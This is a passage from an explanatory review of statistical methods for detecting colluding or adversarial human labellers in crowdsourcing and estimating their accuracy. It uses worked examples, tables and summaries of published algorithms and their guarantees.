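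When workers have labelled different items, a project can also compute several estimates of each worker's error rate. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) divides the other workers into pairs and calculates one estimate from each pair.

### More than two labels

The pattern also holds with $K$ possible labels under the one-coin model, which gives each labeller a single accuracy $a$. Skill is then $(Ka-1)/(K-1)$, and the agreement rate $r$ is rescaled to $(Kr-1)/(K-1)$.

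Full confusion matrices are harder to estimate than single accuracies. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) estimates them from the joint answers of three people at a time, although its single-accuracy model needs only pairs. With ten labels, a table of joint answers has 100 cells for two people and 1,000 for three, so triples require many more shared items. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recovers the confusion matrices from pairs alone. In the simplest case, it assumes that for every class, someone in the crowd never gives that label to an item from another class.

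For ordinary crowds, these methods recover labels about as well as EM does. Ibrahim and colleagues compared them on 19,033 documents that 762 workers had judged for relevance. The pair-based method, followed by EM, got 29.8 per cent of the labels wrong and took 53 seconds. The triple-based method got 29.6 per cent wrong in 920 seconds, and plain Dawid–Skene got 30.0 per cent wrong in three seconds. The stronger reason to study pairwise agreement is that it can expose labellers who violate the model's assumptions.

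### What a colluding pair changes

Two more labellers, Ivy and Jon, agree beforehand to give identical answers, which are right 30 per cent of the time. Each has a skill of −0.4. The table shows the product for every pair.

| | Fay | Gus | Hal | Ivy | Jon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | – | 0.48 | 0.32 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| Gus | 0.48 | – | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Hal | 0.32 | 0.24 | – | −0.16 | −0.16 |
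| Ivy | −0.32 | −0.24 | −0.16 | – | 1.00 |
| Jon | −0.32 | −0.24 | −0.16 | 1.00 | – |

Two independent labellers with skills of −0.4 would have an entry of 0.16, the product of their skills, but the entry for Ivy and Jon is 1.00. Every other entry fits the product of the two labellers' skills, because the colluders' errors are unrelated to those of Fay, Gus and Hal.

This one bad value is enough to make Triangular Estimation fail. Since 1.00 is the largest product in the table, the algorithm uses Ivy and Jon as the reference pair for each of the honest labellers. Fay's squared skill comes out as 0.32 × 0.32 / 1.00, or 0.10, so her estimated skill is 0.32 in size instead of 0.8. Gus gets 0.24 and Hal 0.16, while the colluders' estimates are still 0.4 in size. The algorithm then sets each person's sign by adding up their products with everyone else. The 1.00 gives Ivy and Jon the largest totals,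 so they are classed as honest, with estimated accuracies of 0.70. Fay, Gus and Hal get 0.34, 0.38 and 0.42. The five true skills have a positive average, as the method requires, so the failure comes entirely from violating the independence assumption.

### Discarding extreme values

Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, designed a method that can tolerate such entries. They treat an adversary's whole row and column as corrupted, because an adversary need not follow any model and could make any of these entries misleading. They aim to recover everyone else's skills without knowing which rows are corrupted.

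The algorithm takes the table of products with the minus signs removed, a list of the pairs who share items, and a number $F$, the most adversaries that any labeller is assumed to share items with. If we write $X_{ij}$ for the entries, the task is to find numbers $u_i$ for the rows and $v_j$ for the columns such that $u_iv_j$ matches $X_{ij}$ wherever the entry is sound. The algorithm starts from arbitrary positive values of $v_j$ and repeats these steps:

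1. For each row $i$, calculate $X_{ij}/v_j$ for every labeller $j$ who shares items with $i$. In a sound table with the right values of $v_j$, these ratios are all equal.
2. Discard the $F$ largest and the $F$ smallest ratios. If fewer than $F$ lie above or below the current $u_i$, discard only those.
3. Set $u_i$ to the average of the remaining ratios.
4. Update each $v_j$ in the same way, using the ratios $X_{ij}/u_i$.

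Pairs of labellers with no shared items give no ratio. Once the values converge, $u_iv_i$ is the square of labeller $i$'s skill, which is the missing diagonal entry.

If the current values for the other four people are already correct, at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, the ratios in Ivy's row from Fay, Gus and Hal are all 0.4. The ratio from Jon is 1.00/0.4, or 2.5. A plain average of all four ratios would be 0.93. With $F=1$, the algorithm discards the 2.5 and leaves Ivy at 0.4.

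Ma and Olshevsky then restore the signs by looking for the assignment of plus and minus signs that contradicts as few entries of the original table as possible. In the example, the products are positive among Fay, Gus and Hal, positive between Ivy and Jon, and negative between the two groups. The signs therefore divide the crowd into two camps, and we can tell which camp is adversarial by assuming that the majority is honest.

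The project can then convert each person's skill into a log-odds weight. Fay's weight is 2.20, Gus's is 1.39 and Hal's is 0.85, while Ivy and Jon each get −0.85.

### How much overlap this requires

Ma and Olshevsky proved a necessary and sufficient condition for the algorithm to recover the honest labellers' skills. The condition applies to a network in which each labeller appears as two points, one for their row and one for their column, and each observed entry is a link. For any two groups of points that don't overlap, at least one group must contain a point with $2F+1$ or more links to points outside its own group.

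This condition follows from the trimming. Of those $2F+1$ outside values, at most $F$ come from adversaries, so discarding $F$ from each end always leaves some influence from an honest outsider. That influence pulls the group's estimates towards everyone else's. Without enough links, adversaries can supply values that match each group's existing ones. The algorithm then discards the honest outsiders' values as extremes, and the two groups never converge.

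In the small example, each honest labeller shares items with two adversaries, so $F$ should be 2 and every labeller needs at least five partners, but each has only four. Setting $F=1$ still gives the right answer there because the only bad entry happens to be the one for the pair of colluders, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

If the project chooses at random which pairs of labellers share items, the method can tolerate adversaries making up roughly $1/(2\ln\ln n)$ of the $n$ labellers. This comes to 26 per cent for 1,000 labellers. Ma and Olshevsky point out that it would still be about 16 per cent for ten billion, which is more than the Earth's population. The formula describes very large crowds, so the figure for 1,000 is only a rough guide.

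Real crowds often overlap much less than is ideal for the theorem. In one dataset of 164 workers, who judged whether one sentence follows from another, Ma and Olshevsky found that only 9 per cent of the possible pairs of workers shared any items. The average worker has about 15 partners, which limits $F$ to 7, and workers with fewer partners lower the limit further. Platforms where people choose their own items are especially vulnerable, since a few adversaries can place themselves among an honest person's few partners. Ma and Olshevsky suggest creating more links by asking people to label some extra items chosen at random.

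The proof also assumes that the honest entries are exact. When two people share only 20 items, their measured product has a standard error of about 0.2, nearly as large as the true value of 0.24 for Gus and Hal. Ma and Olshevsky acknowledge that with few items, even honest labellers' entries can count as corrupted.

### Honest columns in a small space

The rank-one pattern requires each honest labeller to be equally accurate on every class. A labeller who rarely misses a pedestrian but often marks one that isn't there doesn't fit the pattern, so they might look like an adversary. In *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, Panagiotis Traganitis and Georgios Giannakis instead give every honest labeller a full confusion matrix.

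Under the Dawid–Skene model, labellers $s$ and $t$ agree with probability

$$\sigma_{st}=\sum_c\sum_k q_c\,\pi^{(s)}_{ck}\,\pi^{(t)}_{ck}$$

The formula adds up the chance that the truth is $c$ and both people answer $k$, over every truth $c$ and answer $k$. For Fay and Gus with balanced classes, each truth contributes 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), for a total of 0.74, as before.

Now describe each labeller by a list of $K^2$ numbers, $\sqrt{q_c}\,\pi^{(t)}_{ck}$, one for each combination of truth and answer. The agreement rate $\sigma_{st}$ is what we get by multiplying two people's lists entry by entry and adding up the results. An honest labeller's column in the agreement matrix is therefore a mixture of the same $K^2$ basic columns, weighted by that person's list. With 100 labellers and yes-or-no labels, each column has 100 entries, but the honest columns all lie in a space of at most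 four dimensions. (In fact, three are enough, because the probabilities in each row of a confusion matrix add up to 1.)

Adversaries may study every item and coordinate their answers, but the method assumes that they can't see the honest labellers' answers. Given the true labels, their errors are therefore independent of the honest labellers' errors. The agreement rate between an honest labeller and an adversary then still has the same form, with the adversary's average error rates in place of a fixed confusion matrix. An honest labeller's whole column therefore stays in the small space, including the entries for adversaries, but an adversary's column can fall outside it because two adversaries can agree at any rate.

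The table of products shows this in its simplest form. With the squares of the skills on the diagonal, Fay's column is (0.64, 0.48, 0.32, −0.32, −0.32). Gus's column is 0.75 times Fay's, and Hal's is half of Fay's. Ivy's column is −0.5 times Fay's except for the last entry, which is 1.00 instead of 0.16.

### From the agreement matrix to a list of suspects

Traganitis and Giannakis turn this into a detector in five steps.

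1. Calculate the agreement rate for every pair who share items, and mark the other pairs as missing.
2. Split the table into a part with a simple pattern and a part with a few exceptions. This technique, robust principal component analysis, looks for a low-rank matrix $C$ and a mostly empty matrix $S$ that add up to the observed rates. Each person's perfect agreement with themselves should end up in $S$. The low-rank pattern in $C$ also supplies values for the missing pairs.
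3. Rebuild each column of $C$ as a mixture of other columns, with a penalty that keeps most of the mixing coefficients at or near zero. An honest column can be rebuilt from other honest ones. Treat large coefficients as links between labellers, and use the links to divide the crowd into two groups.
4. Decide which group is honest. It is either the larger one or the one that contains a labeller whom the project already trusts.
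5. Combine the suspects' labels into a single answer per item with Dawid–Skene. Then run Dawid–Skene again on the honest labellers' answers, with the combined answer as one extra labeller.

The project must set the strength of the penalty in step 3. Traganitis and Giannakis try nine values and keep the one that produces the group closest to a space of $K^2$ dimensions.

Step 2 could remove some of the evidence. The excess agreement between Ivy and Jon affects only one pair in the table, and $S$ is meant to absorb isolated exceptions like this. If it did, the columns left in $C$ would all look like those of honest labellers. A larger ring produces a block of high agreement rates, which is harder to treat as a few exceptions.

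The method needs more than $K^2$ honest labellers with distinct error patterns, where $K$ is the number of classes. With three classes, a crowd of 60 needs at least ten honest labellers, so it could in principle include up to 50 adversaries. But if adversaries are not a minority, a project needs a trusted labeller to identify the honest group, because picking the larger group no longer works. With ten classes, the method needs at least 101 honest labellers, which is more than many projects employ. There is also no proof that the clustering finds the right groups, even when these conditions hold.

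### Weights or named suspects

The next table compares the two methods.

| | Ma and Olshevsky | Traganitis and Giannakis |
|---|---|---|
| Honest labellers | One accuracy each | A full confusion matrix each, better than random |
| Adversaries | Can do anything, including copying honest labellers | Can't see honest labellers' answers |
| Pairs with no shared items | Skipped | Filled in from the low-rank pattern |
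| Which camp is honest | The majority | The majority, or the one with a trusted labeller |
| Result | A skill and a voting weight for everyone | Two groups, one of them suspects |
| Proof that it works | Yes, if agreement rates are exact and the network is well connected | None |

Adversaries who can see other people's answers could get a good labeller dismissed by copying her. If several of them copied Fay, they would agree with her on every item, her column would no longer fit the honest pattern, and the clustering might put her among the suspects. Ma and Olshevsky's algorithm would discard the copiers' entries from Fay's row as extremes, provided that there were no more than $F$ copiers. A platform that displays earlier ratings next to each item, as many review sites do, can't safely assume that adversaries don't know the honest answers.

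Missing pairs are a problem for both methods. Skipping them leaves fewer ratios to average, and filling them in relies on a pattern that the adversaries may have distorted. Ignoring the problem is worse. Ibrahim and colleagues describe an early method that compares items instead of labellers and requires every labeller to label every item. On the data with 164 workers, where each worker had labelled about 49 of the 800 items, this method got 49 per cent of the labels wrong, compared with 10 per cent for majority vote.

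Weights are enough if the goal is only better labels, but a weighted vote still counts copies as separate voters. Suppose Fay, Gus and Hal label an item along with six accounts that all give Ivy's answer. The six have a combined weight of −5.08 and the honest three have 4.43, so the vote always returns the opposite of the colluders' answer. That result is right 70 per cent of the time, while Fay, Gus and Hal by themselves would be right 90 per cent of the time. Traganitis and Giannakis avoid this by merging the suspects into one labeller before the final vote.

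A project that wants to stop paying adversaries has to identify them. Flagging everyone to whom Ma and Olshevsky's method gives a negative skill would catch an honest person who had misread the instructions and miss any colluder who is usually right. Colluders who answer correctly on 90 per cent of items and share the same errors on the rest would get a skill of 0.8 and the same weight as Fay. They can still be detected because they agree with one another on every item, while independent labellers with that accuracy would agree on 82 per cent. In simulations, Traganitis and Giannakis detected such rings almost perfectly. But when the colluders made ordinary, independent mistakes on most items and coordinated on only a few, the clustering put the whole crowd in one group and detected no adversaries.

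## Adversaries who coordinate or choose their targets

Colluders who coordinate on only a few items may have no interest in the others. For example, a firm that buys false reviews gains nothing by mislabelling products other than its own and its rivals'.

### A few accounts against a few honest labels

The power of a group of colluders depends on how many honest people labelled the same item, not on the size of the crowd. The table below shows how often the majority vote is correct when each honest labeller is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and the colluders all give the same wrong answer.

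| Honest labels on the item | No colluders | Two colluders | Four colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 90% | 51% | 0% |
| 5 | 94% | 74% | 33% |
| 9 | 98% | 91% | 74% |

Four accounts make up only 0.4 per cent of a crowd of 1,000, but if each item has three honest labels, those accounts outvote the honest labellers on every item that all four label.

Such accounts can also look reliable. Suppose two colluders label 200 items. They answer 190 correctly, for an accuracy of 95 per cent, and give the same wrong answer on the other ten, each of which has only one honest label. They outvote the honest labeller on all ten, so if the majority is right on the other 190, the colluders agree with it on every item. The honest people who labelled the ten targets look less reliable than the colluders because they disagree with the majority on those items.

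Screening by average agreement therefore misses them. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, compared each worker's labels with the majority label from the seven others who labelled the same text. It discarded the work of anyone who agreed less than 25 per cent of the time, and later admitted only workers who had labelled at least 20 texts and agreed at least half the time. These rules are a sensible guard against people who don't read the texts, but someone who is wrong on ten chosen items in 200 would pass easily.

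*Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (Kurve, Miller and Kesidis, 2013) proposed a model of a selective adversary. In the model, each item has a difficulty and each labeller has a skill level. The adversary answers easy items correctly, gives wrong answers to harder items within their skill, and guesses on the rest. However, the experiments covered only a simpler adversary, who gives wrong answers to every item they can solve.

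A project can also give each labeller a separate confusion matrix for each group of items, such as pictures of men and pictures of women. This can expose someone who mislabels one group, but only if the project's grouping separates the items that person targets from the rest. The version that Ibrahim and colleagues describe also needs gold questions to estimate the matrices.

### Penalties for disagreement

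Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman proposed two detectors that assume no particular adversary strategy (*Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing*, 2014). They extended the analysis in a 2017 paper. Both detectors ignore items on which everyone agrees. On each contested item, the labellers who answered 1 receive one unit of penalty in total, as do those who answered 0.

The soft version divides each unit of penalty equally among the labellers who gave the same answer. If four people answer 1 and one answers 0, the four get 0.25 each and the dissenter gets 1. A labeller's soft penalty is the average over the contested items they labelled, and a labeller with a high penalty is treated as a suspect.

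If there are no adversaries and the average accuracy is above one half, more accurate labellers have lower expected penalties. Jagabathula and colleagues also showed that, for the method to catch labellers who always answer 1, the share of honest labellers multiplied by their average accuracy must be above one half, and 1 must not be too common among the true labels. By their formula, with five labels per item, 80 per cent of the crowd honest and an average honest accuracy of 90 per cent, these labellers get a higher expected penalty than honest ones as long as fewer than 81 per cent of the true labels are 1. If 70 per cent of the crowd is honest and 80 per cent accurate, that limit drops to 37 per cent, so the method would fail even on balanced classes.

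Colluders can exploit the soft version because agreeing with one another lowers their penalties. In the next example, six honest labellers (H1 to H6) each label two items correctly, while three colluders (C1 to C3) label all six items incorrectly. Every true label is 1. The last two columns are for the hard version, explained below.

| Item | Answered 1 | Answered 0 | Honest labeller charged | Colluder charged |
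|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H1, H2 | C1, C2, C3 | H1 | C1 |
| 2 | H2, H3 | C1, C2, C3 | H2 | C1 |
| 3 | H3, H4 | C1, C2, C3 | H3 | C2 |
| 4 | H4, H5 | C1, C2, C3 | H4 | C2 |
| 5 | H5, H6 | C1, C2, C3 | H5 | C3 |
| 6 | H6, H1 | C1, C2, C3 | H6 | C3 |

Each honest labeller has a soft penalty of 1/2 and each colluder has 1/3. Removing the three labellers with the highest penalties would remove three honest ones. Honest labellers outnumber colluders two to one in this crowd, but the colluders outvote them on every item, and EM started from the majority vote also gets every label wrong.

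### Charging one person on each side

The hard version charges a whole unit to one person on each side of a contested item. It adds up a labeller's penalties without dividing by their workload. To choose whom to charge, it looks at all the items together and spreads the penalties as evenly as the labels allow. If labeller $t$ ends up with $p_t$ penalties, the algorithm minimises

$$\sum_t \frac{p_t(p_t+1)}{2}$$

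A person's fourth penalty adds 4 to this sum, while another person's first adds 1. The resulting assignment is called an optimal semi-matching. The idea comes from the problem of sharing jobs among machines to minimise their average finishing time.

The table shows one such assignment. Each honest labeller has a penalty of 1 and each colluder has 2, so the three highest penalties now belong to the colluders. The sum is 6 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 15, and no other assignment gives a lower sum.

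The hard version resists collusion because every false answer that starts a dispute creates a penalty that must go to someone who gave that answer. The three colluders share six penalties for their false answers on six items, while the honest side's six penalties are shared among six people. Colluders can reduce their individual penalties only by disputing fewer items or adding accounts.

In this small example, summing the soft penalties instead of averaging them would give the same totals. The balancing matters for honest people who label a lot. Suppose a diligent labeller shares each of ten contested items with a different honest person who labels nothing else. Equal division would give her a total of 5, but the optimal semi-matching gives her at most 1 because the others can take the rest. But if she is the only honest labeller on those items, she gets all ten penalties.

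The project can also use the penalties to choose the labels. For each item, it takes the answer whose charged labeller has the lower total penalty, or chooses at random if the totals are equal. This method labels all six items in the example correctly.

Jagabathula and colleagues proved a limit on the damage that $k$ adversaries can do to this rule, even if they collude perfectly and see every honest answer. In the simplest case, every item has at least one honest labeller, and honest labellers are always right. If each item is assigned to one of its honest labellers as evenly as possible, and those labellers receive $d_1\ge d_2\ge\dots$ items, the adversaries can corrupt at most $d_1+\dots+d_{2k}$ labels, or $d_1+\dots+d_k$ if at most one adversary ever answers correctly. In the example every $d$ is 1, so three colluders who are always wrong can corrupt at most three of the six items. Each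 honest labeller who makes mistakes adds another term to the sum.

Some damage is unavoidable, whatever method the project uses to combine the labels. A group of $k$ adversaries can pick $k$ honest people and contradict them on the items that no other honest person labelled. The two groups then look the same, so in the worst case at least half of those items come out wrong. H1, H2 and H3 are the only honest labellers on items 1 and 2, so three colluders can always corrupt one item. If every item has $r$ honest labels, $k$ adversaries can corrupt at least half of $k/r$ items, with $k/r$ rounded down. With five honest labels per item, 50 adversaries can corrupt at least five items.

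### Filtering real and simulated crowds

Jagabathula and colleagues tested both versions on five real datasets. They removed the labeller with the highest penalty, recalculated everyone's penalties and repeated this up to ten times. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for two of the six aggregation methods.

| Dataset | Majority vote | After soft filter | After hard filter | EM | EM after hard filter |
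|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 91.9 | 92.1 | 92.5 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| Order of events | 93.9 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Document relevance, 711 items | 74.3 | 75.4 | 80.5 | 70.2 | 81.2 |
| Document relevance, 2,269 items | 64.2 | 64.2 | 67.8 | 67.0 | 68.6 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 69.6 | 69.8 | 73.3 | 71.2 | 71.7 |

The hard filter helped most where the original labels were poor. Much of the 9.8 per cent average gain came from one method by Karger and colleagues, designed for crowds where everyone has the same workload. That method's accuracy on the first dataset rose from 49.7 to 91.6 per cent. EM gained only 3.4 per cent on average across the five datasets.

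These results also somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers used the true labels to choose how many people to remove. When they tried every number from one to ten, the hard filter lowered accuracy in 30 per cent of cases and matched or improved it in the rest. Many of the people removed gave almost everything the same label or answered independently of the truth. A few were accurate on only one class of tweet, perhaps because they read sentiment differently. The results don't show that the filter caught colluders, and the case that it resists collusion rests mainly on the proofs.

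Simulations in the 2014 paper show that removing adversaries can increase errors. Of 100 labellers, about 30 were adversaries and the rest were always right. When the adversaries were always wrong and labelled many items, filtering out 15 labellers increased EM's errors by 49 per cent. EM had been getting useful information from the adversaries by reversing their answers, and the filter removed some of those answers. The filter also removed honest labellers, as only 59 per cent of those removed were adversaries.

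### Recovering error rates despite collusion

In *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, Matthäus Kleindessner and Pranjal Awasthi estimate every labeller's error rate instead of filtering labellers out. In their model, an honest labeller has the same accuracy, above one half, on every item. A colluder's chance of error can vary arbitrarily from item to item. Colluders can agree beforehand on which items to get wrong, but they cannot adapt to honest labellers' answers.

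The method starts from the same pairwise agreement rates as the matrix methods. For labellers $s$ and $t$, the share of items on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree is

$$(2a_s-1)(2a_t-1)+4c_{st}$$

Here $a$ is a labeller's average accuracy, and $c_{st}$ is the covariance of the two labellers' chances of error across items. The covariance is positive if they tend to err on the same items. An honest labeller's chance of error is the same on every item, so their covariance with anyone else is zero. Ivy and Jon, the colluders from the agreement table, are each right 30 per cent of the time and always agree. Their entry of 1.00 is 0.16 (the product of their skills) plus 0.84 (four times their covariance of 0.21).

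Allowing for covariances creates more unknowns than equations. Eight labellers provide 28 agreement rates, but they have eight accuracies and 28 covariances. Kleindessner and Awasthi therefore assume that at least $n/2+2$ of the $n$ labellers are honest. That means six in a crowd of eight and 52 in a crowd of 100, so the larger crowd can include up to 48 adversaries.

The algorithm then works by trial:

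1. Choose three labellers, suppose that they are honest, and calculate their accuracies from their agreement with one another.
2. Use their agreement with everyone else to calculate the other accuracies, and then all the covariances.
3. Check whether at least $n/2+2$ people have error rates below one half and covariances close to zero with everyone.
4. Repeat with other trios and keep the solution that fits best.

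At least one trio in eight is entirely honest, so 35 random trios have a 99 per cent chance of including one. When the agreement rates are exact, two different solutions cannot both pass the check, because any two groups of $n/2+2$ people share at least four members, and three honest people are enough to determine everybody's accuracy.

This argument fails if exactly half the crowd is honest. Kleindessner and Awasthi give a case with two solutions, each with a different half as the honest one, and in both solutions everyone is right more often than not. Assuming better-than-chance accuracy therefore doesn't settle which solution is correct, although it would resolve the mirror symmetry between a solution and its inverse.

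The guarantee also weakens quickly when data are limited. The bound on the error in the estimated accuracies is proportional to the fourth root of the error in the agreement rates. Halving the bound therefore requires agreement rates 16 times as precise, which takes about 256 times as many shared items.

The project can recover the labels by taking a log-odds vote among only the people whose covariances are close to zero, so that colluders don't count as independent voters. It can also keep everyone and weight each vote by $2a-1$.

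A lone selective adversary passes the test, because the test detects only errors that two people make together. A pair of colluders can pass it too. Suppose two people share 200 items, are independently right 90 per cent of the time on 198 of them, and coordinate a wrong answer on the other two. Their agreement rate is then about 1.6 percentage points higher than their overall accuracies would predict if they worked independently, while the sampling error is nearly 3 points. A project would need several thousand shared items to detect the difference.

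### A reliable minority and a manager

A project can succeed without an honest majority of labellers if someone trustworthy checks a few items. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Jacob Steinhardt, Gregory Valiant and Moses Charikar consider $n$ raters who score the quality of $n$ items between 0 and 1. A fraction $\alpha$ of the raters are reliable, and the rest can collude with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave. The project's manager wants to select the best fraction $\beta$ of the items, and rates some randomly chosen items after the raters have finished.

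Let $k$ be the number of ratings from each rater and $k_0$ the number from the manager. Apart from constant factors, it is enough to have

$$k\ge\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4},\qquad k_0\ge\frac{\ln(1/(\alpha\beta\epsilon))}{\beta\epsilon^2}$$

With 99 per cent probability, the average quality of the selected items is then at most $\epsilon$ below that of the true best items. Neither bound depends on $n$, so the workloads do not grow with the size of the crowd.

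The manager's work stays constant because there are only a few candidate opinions to choose between. The reliable raters roughly agree on which items are best, so they form one group containing a fraction $\alpha$ of the crowd. If $\alpha$ is a quarter, there can be at most four separate groups of that size, however large the crowd is. Each group provides a complete opinion about all the items. The manager can find out which opinion is right by checking a random sample of items. This sample need not grow with the number of items, just as an opinion poll of a large country needs no more people than one of a small country. It must be larger when good items are rare or when the project requires greater precision.

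Finding the groups is harder, because two raters in a large crowd will almost certainly have rated no items in common. The algorithm fills in the missing ratings by looking for a table with a simple pattern, as the matrix methods do. It also lets each rater endorse only a fraction $\beta$ of the items, which prevents a spammer from gaining influence by giving top marks to half the items. It then picks the raters whose completed rows best match the manager's ratings and averages those rows.

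The bounds are more useful for showing how the required number of ratings grows than for deciding how many to collect. With $\alpha=0.3$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula for $k$ gives 3.7 million ratings per person before any constant factor, and the formula for $k_0$ gives about 5,800 ratings by the manager. Steinhardt and colleagues think the bound on $k$ could be improved, while the bound on $k_0$ is already close to the minimum when $\alpha$ is no larger than $\beta$. The proof requires that reliable raters err independently, roughly share the manager's ranking and receive items at random.

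Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, asked how small the reliable minority can be. In their model, each person gives yes-or-no answers on $r$ random items, and reliable people err with probability $p$ on each. A fixed number of checked items is enough to recover almost all the labels if

$$\alpha>\frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}$$

If each person labels ten items and reliable labellers make no errors, the reliable share only has to be larger than one in 1,024. There are $2^{10}$ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, and above this threshold the correct set always gets more than an equal share, so the project can rule out any set that gets less. At the threshold, the adversaries can make all sets equally common, so the labels contain no information. However, the crowd must have more than $n^r$ people, where $n$ is the number of items and $r$ is the number each person labels. For 100 items and ten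 answers each, that is more than $10^{20}$ people.

A project that wants a classifier can use its checks to remove adversaries directly. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2021) assumes that reliable people have only a small chance of error on any item. If 20 per cent of a large crowd is reliable and errs at most 1 per cent of the time, at least 19.8 per cent of the crowd answers any given item correctly. A wrong answer can therefore get at most 80.2 per cent of the votes, and any answer with more must be right. If no answer passes 80.2 per cent, a trusted expert labels the item and the project drops everyone who got it wrong, which is at least 19.8 per cent of the crowd.

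The number of expert labels does not grow with the amount of training data. However, the guarantee holds only if the reliable people's error rate is below $\alpha/16$, or 1.25 per cent in this example, and few real labellers are that accurate on difficult items.

### What each guarantee requires

| Method | Honest labellers | Trusted checks | Overlap between labellers | What colluders may know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
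| Hard penalties | A majority, mostly without errors | None | At least one correct honest label per item | Every honest answer |
| Kleindessner and Awasthi | At least $n/2+2$, each with a fixed accuracy above one half | None | Many shared items per pair | The items, but not the honest answers |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | A known fraction $\alpha$, possibly a minority | A number that doesn't grow with the crowd | Random assignment and many ratings per person | Everything except the manager's ratings |
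| Meister and Valiant | More than $1/(2-2p)^r$ of the crowd | A fixed number | More than $n^r$ people | Everything except the checked items |
| Zeng and Shen | A fraction $\alpha$ with error rates below $\alpha/16$ | A fixed number | Several labels per item | Everything except the expert's labels |

The three methods with trusted checks can work when honest raters are a minority, but no method that uses labels alone is guaranteed to. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that when $\alpha$ is below one half, the adversaries can copy the reliable raters' pattern of ratings with the items shuffled. The crowd then contains two equally large and equally consistent groups, and it is impossible to tell from the labels which one is honest.

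An honest majority in the crowd doesn't protect every item either. If an item has one honest label and one from an adversary whose record is just as good, the project can't tell from the labels which answer is right. It needs another honest label for that item, or a trusted person to check it. The manager's random sample is no substitute, because it is meant to identify a reliable group and will probably miss a handful of targeted items.

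## Accuracy as the share of adversaries grows

When adversaries spread their errors over all the items instead of targeting particular ones, the damage depends mainly on their share of the labels. A short calculation gives the share at which wrong labels start to outnumber right ones.

### The break-even share

Suppose honest labellers are right with probability $a$, adversaries supply a share $r$ of the labels, and each adversary reverses the true label with flip probability $p$. A label drawn at random is then correct with probability

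$$\rho=(1-r)a+r(1-p)$$

Setting $\rho$ to one half and solving for $r$ gives the break-even share:

$$r^*=\frac{a-\tfrac12}{a+p-1}$$

If honest labellers are right 80 per cent of the time, the break-even share $r^*$ is 37.5 per cent for adversaries who are always wrong and 50 per cent for adversaries with a flip probability of 0.8. With a flip probability of 0.5, $r^*$ is 100 per cent, so adversaries who guess at random never make wrong labels the majority while any honest labellers remain. For adversaries who are always wrong, the break-even share rises to 44 per cent when honest labellers are 90 per cent accurate and falls to 17 per cent when they are 60 per cent accurate.

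The share $r$ is the adversaries' share of the labels rather than of the crowd. Ten adversaries in a crowd of 100 supply half of the labels if each labels nine times as many items as an honest person does.

With more than two possible labels, the way adversaries choose their wrong answers also matters. Suppose there are ten possible labels, and honest labellers are right 80 per cent of the time and spread their errors evenly over the other nine. If the adversaries all give the same wrong answer to an item, the correct label stops being the most common one when they supply 44 per cent of the answers. If they spread their wrong answers evenly over the nine wrong labels, they need to supply 87.5 per cent.

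### Majority votes and classifier rankings

As $r$ approaches the break-even share, a majority vote steadily loses accuracy, but a trained classifier's ranking of items can stay intact until $r$ is close to that share and then reverse.

To see why, suppose every label has the same chance $\rho$ of being correct, whatever the item. The probability that an item with features $x$ gets the label 1 is then

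$$P(\text{label}=1\mid x)=(1-\rho)+(2\rho-1)\,P(z=1\mid x)$$

When $\rho$ is above one half, items that are more likely to be 1s also get the label 1 more often. A classifier that learns these rates from unlimited data therefore ranks items as it would with perfect labels, and its AUC doesn't change. When $\rho$ is below one half, the factor $2\rho-1$ is negative and the order reverses, so an AUC of 0.9 becomes 0.1.

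For example, suppose one photo has a 90 per cent chance of showing a pedestrian and another has a 30 per cent chance. When 30 per cent of the labels come from adversaries who are always wrong, $\rho$ is 0.56. Photos like the first then get the label 1 in 54.8 per cent of cases and photos like the second in 47.6 per cent, so the order is still right. When adversaries supply 40 per cent of the labels, the rates are 48.4 and 50.8 per cent, so the order is reversed.

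With finite data, problems start at a lower share of adversaries, because a classifier has to detect the gap between these rates from a limited number of labels. Without adversaries, the gap between the two photos would be 36 percentage points. At an adversary share of 30 per cent, it is 7.2 points, a fifth as large, and detecting it reliably takes about 25 times as many labels. In general, the number of labels needed is roughly inversely proportional to $(2\rho-1)^2$.

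In the next table, honest labellers are assumed to be right 80 per cent of the time and adversaries to be always wrong. The majority vote uses five labels drawn independently from the crowd.

| Adversaries' share of labels | Random label correct | Majority of five correct | Labels needed to learn the ranking, compared with no adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 94% | 1 |
| 10% | 72% | 86% | 1.9 times |
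| 20% | 64% | 75% | 4.6 times |
| 30% | 56% | 61% | 25 times |
| 35% | 52% | 54% | 225 times |
| 40% | 48% | 46% | The ranking reverses |

When adversaries made up 20 per cent of labellers, a project with plenty of data could train a classifier that ranked items almost perfectly, even though a quarter of its majority-vote labels were wrong. A small project could lose most of its classifier's accuracy well before the share of adversaries reached 37.5 per cent.

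A good AUC doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. Suppose 40 per cent of the labels come from people like Dan, who always answers 1. Photos with a pedestrian then get the label 1 88 per cent of the time, and photos without one get it 52 per cent of the time. A classifier that learns these rates could have an AUC of 1, but if it predicts the more likely label for each photo, it will predict a pedestrian every time. The ranking can also get worse even when adversaries are few if they concentrate their errors on certain items, such as photos taken at night, because $\rho$ then varies with the features.

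### Aggregated labels: how much the adversaries label

Ma and Olshevsky simulated 80 workers and 1,600 yes-or-no items. Twenty of the workers were adversaries who were right 30 per cent of the time. They were split into five groups, and the members of each group gave identical answers. The honest workers were right 65 per cent of the time on average, and each labelled about 4 per cent of the items.

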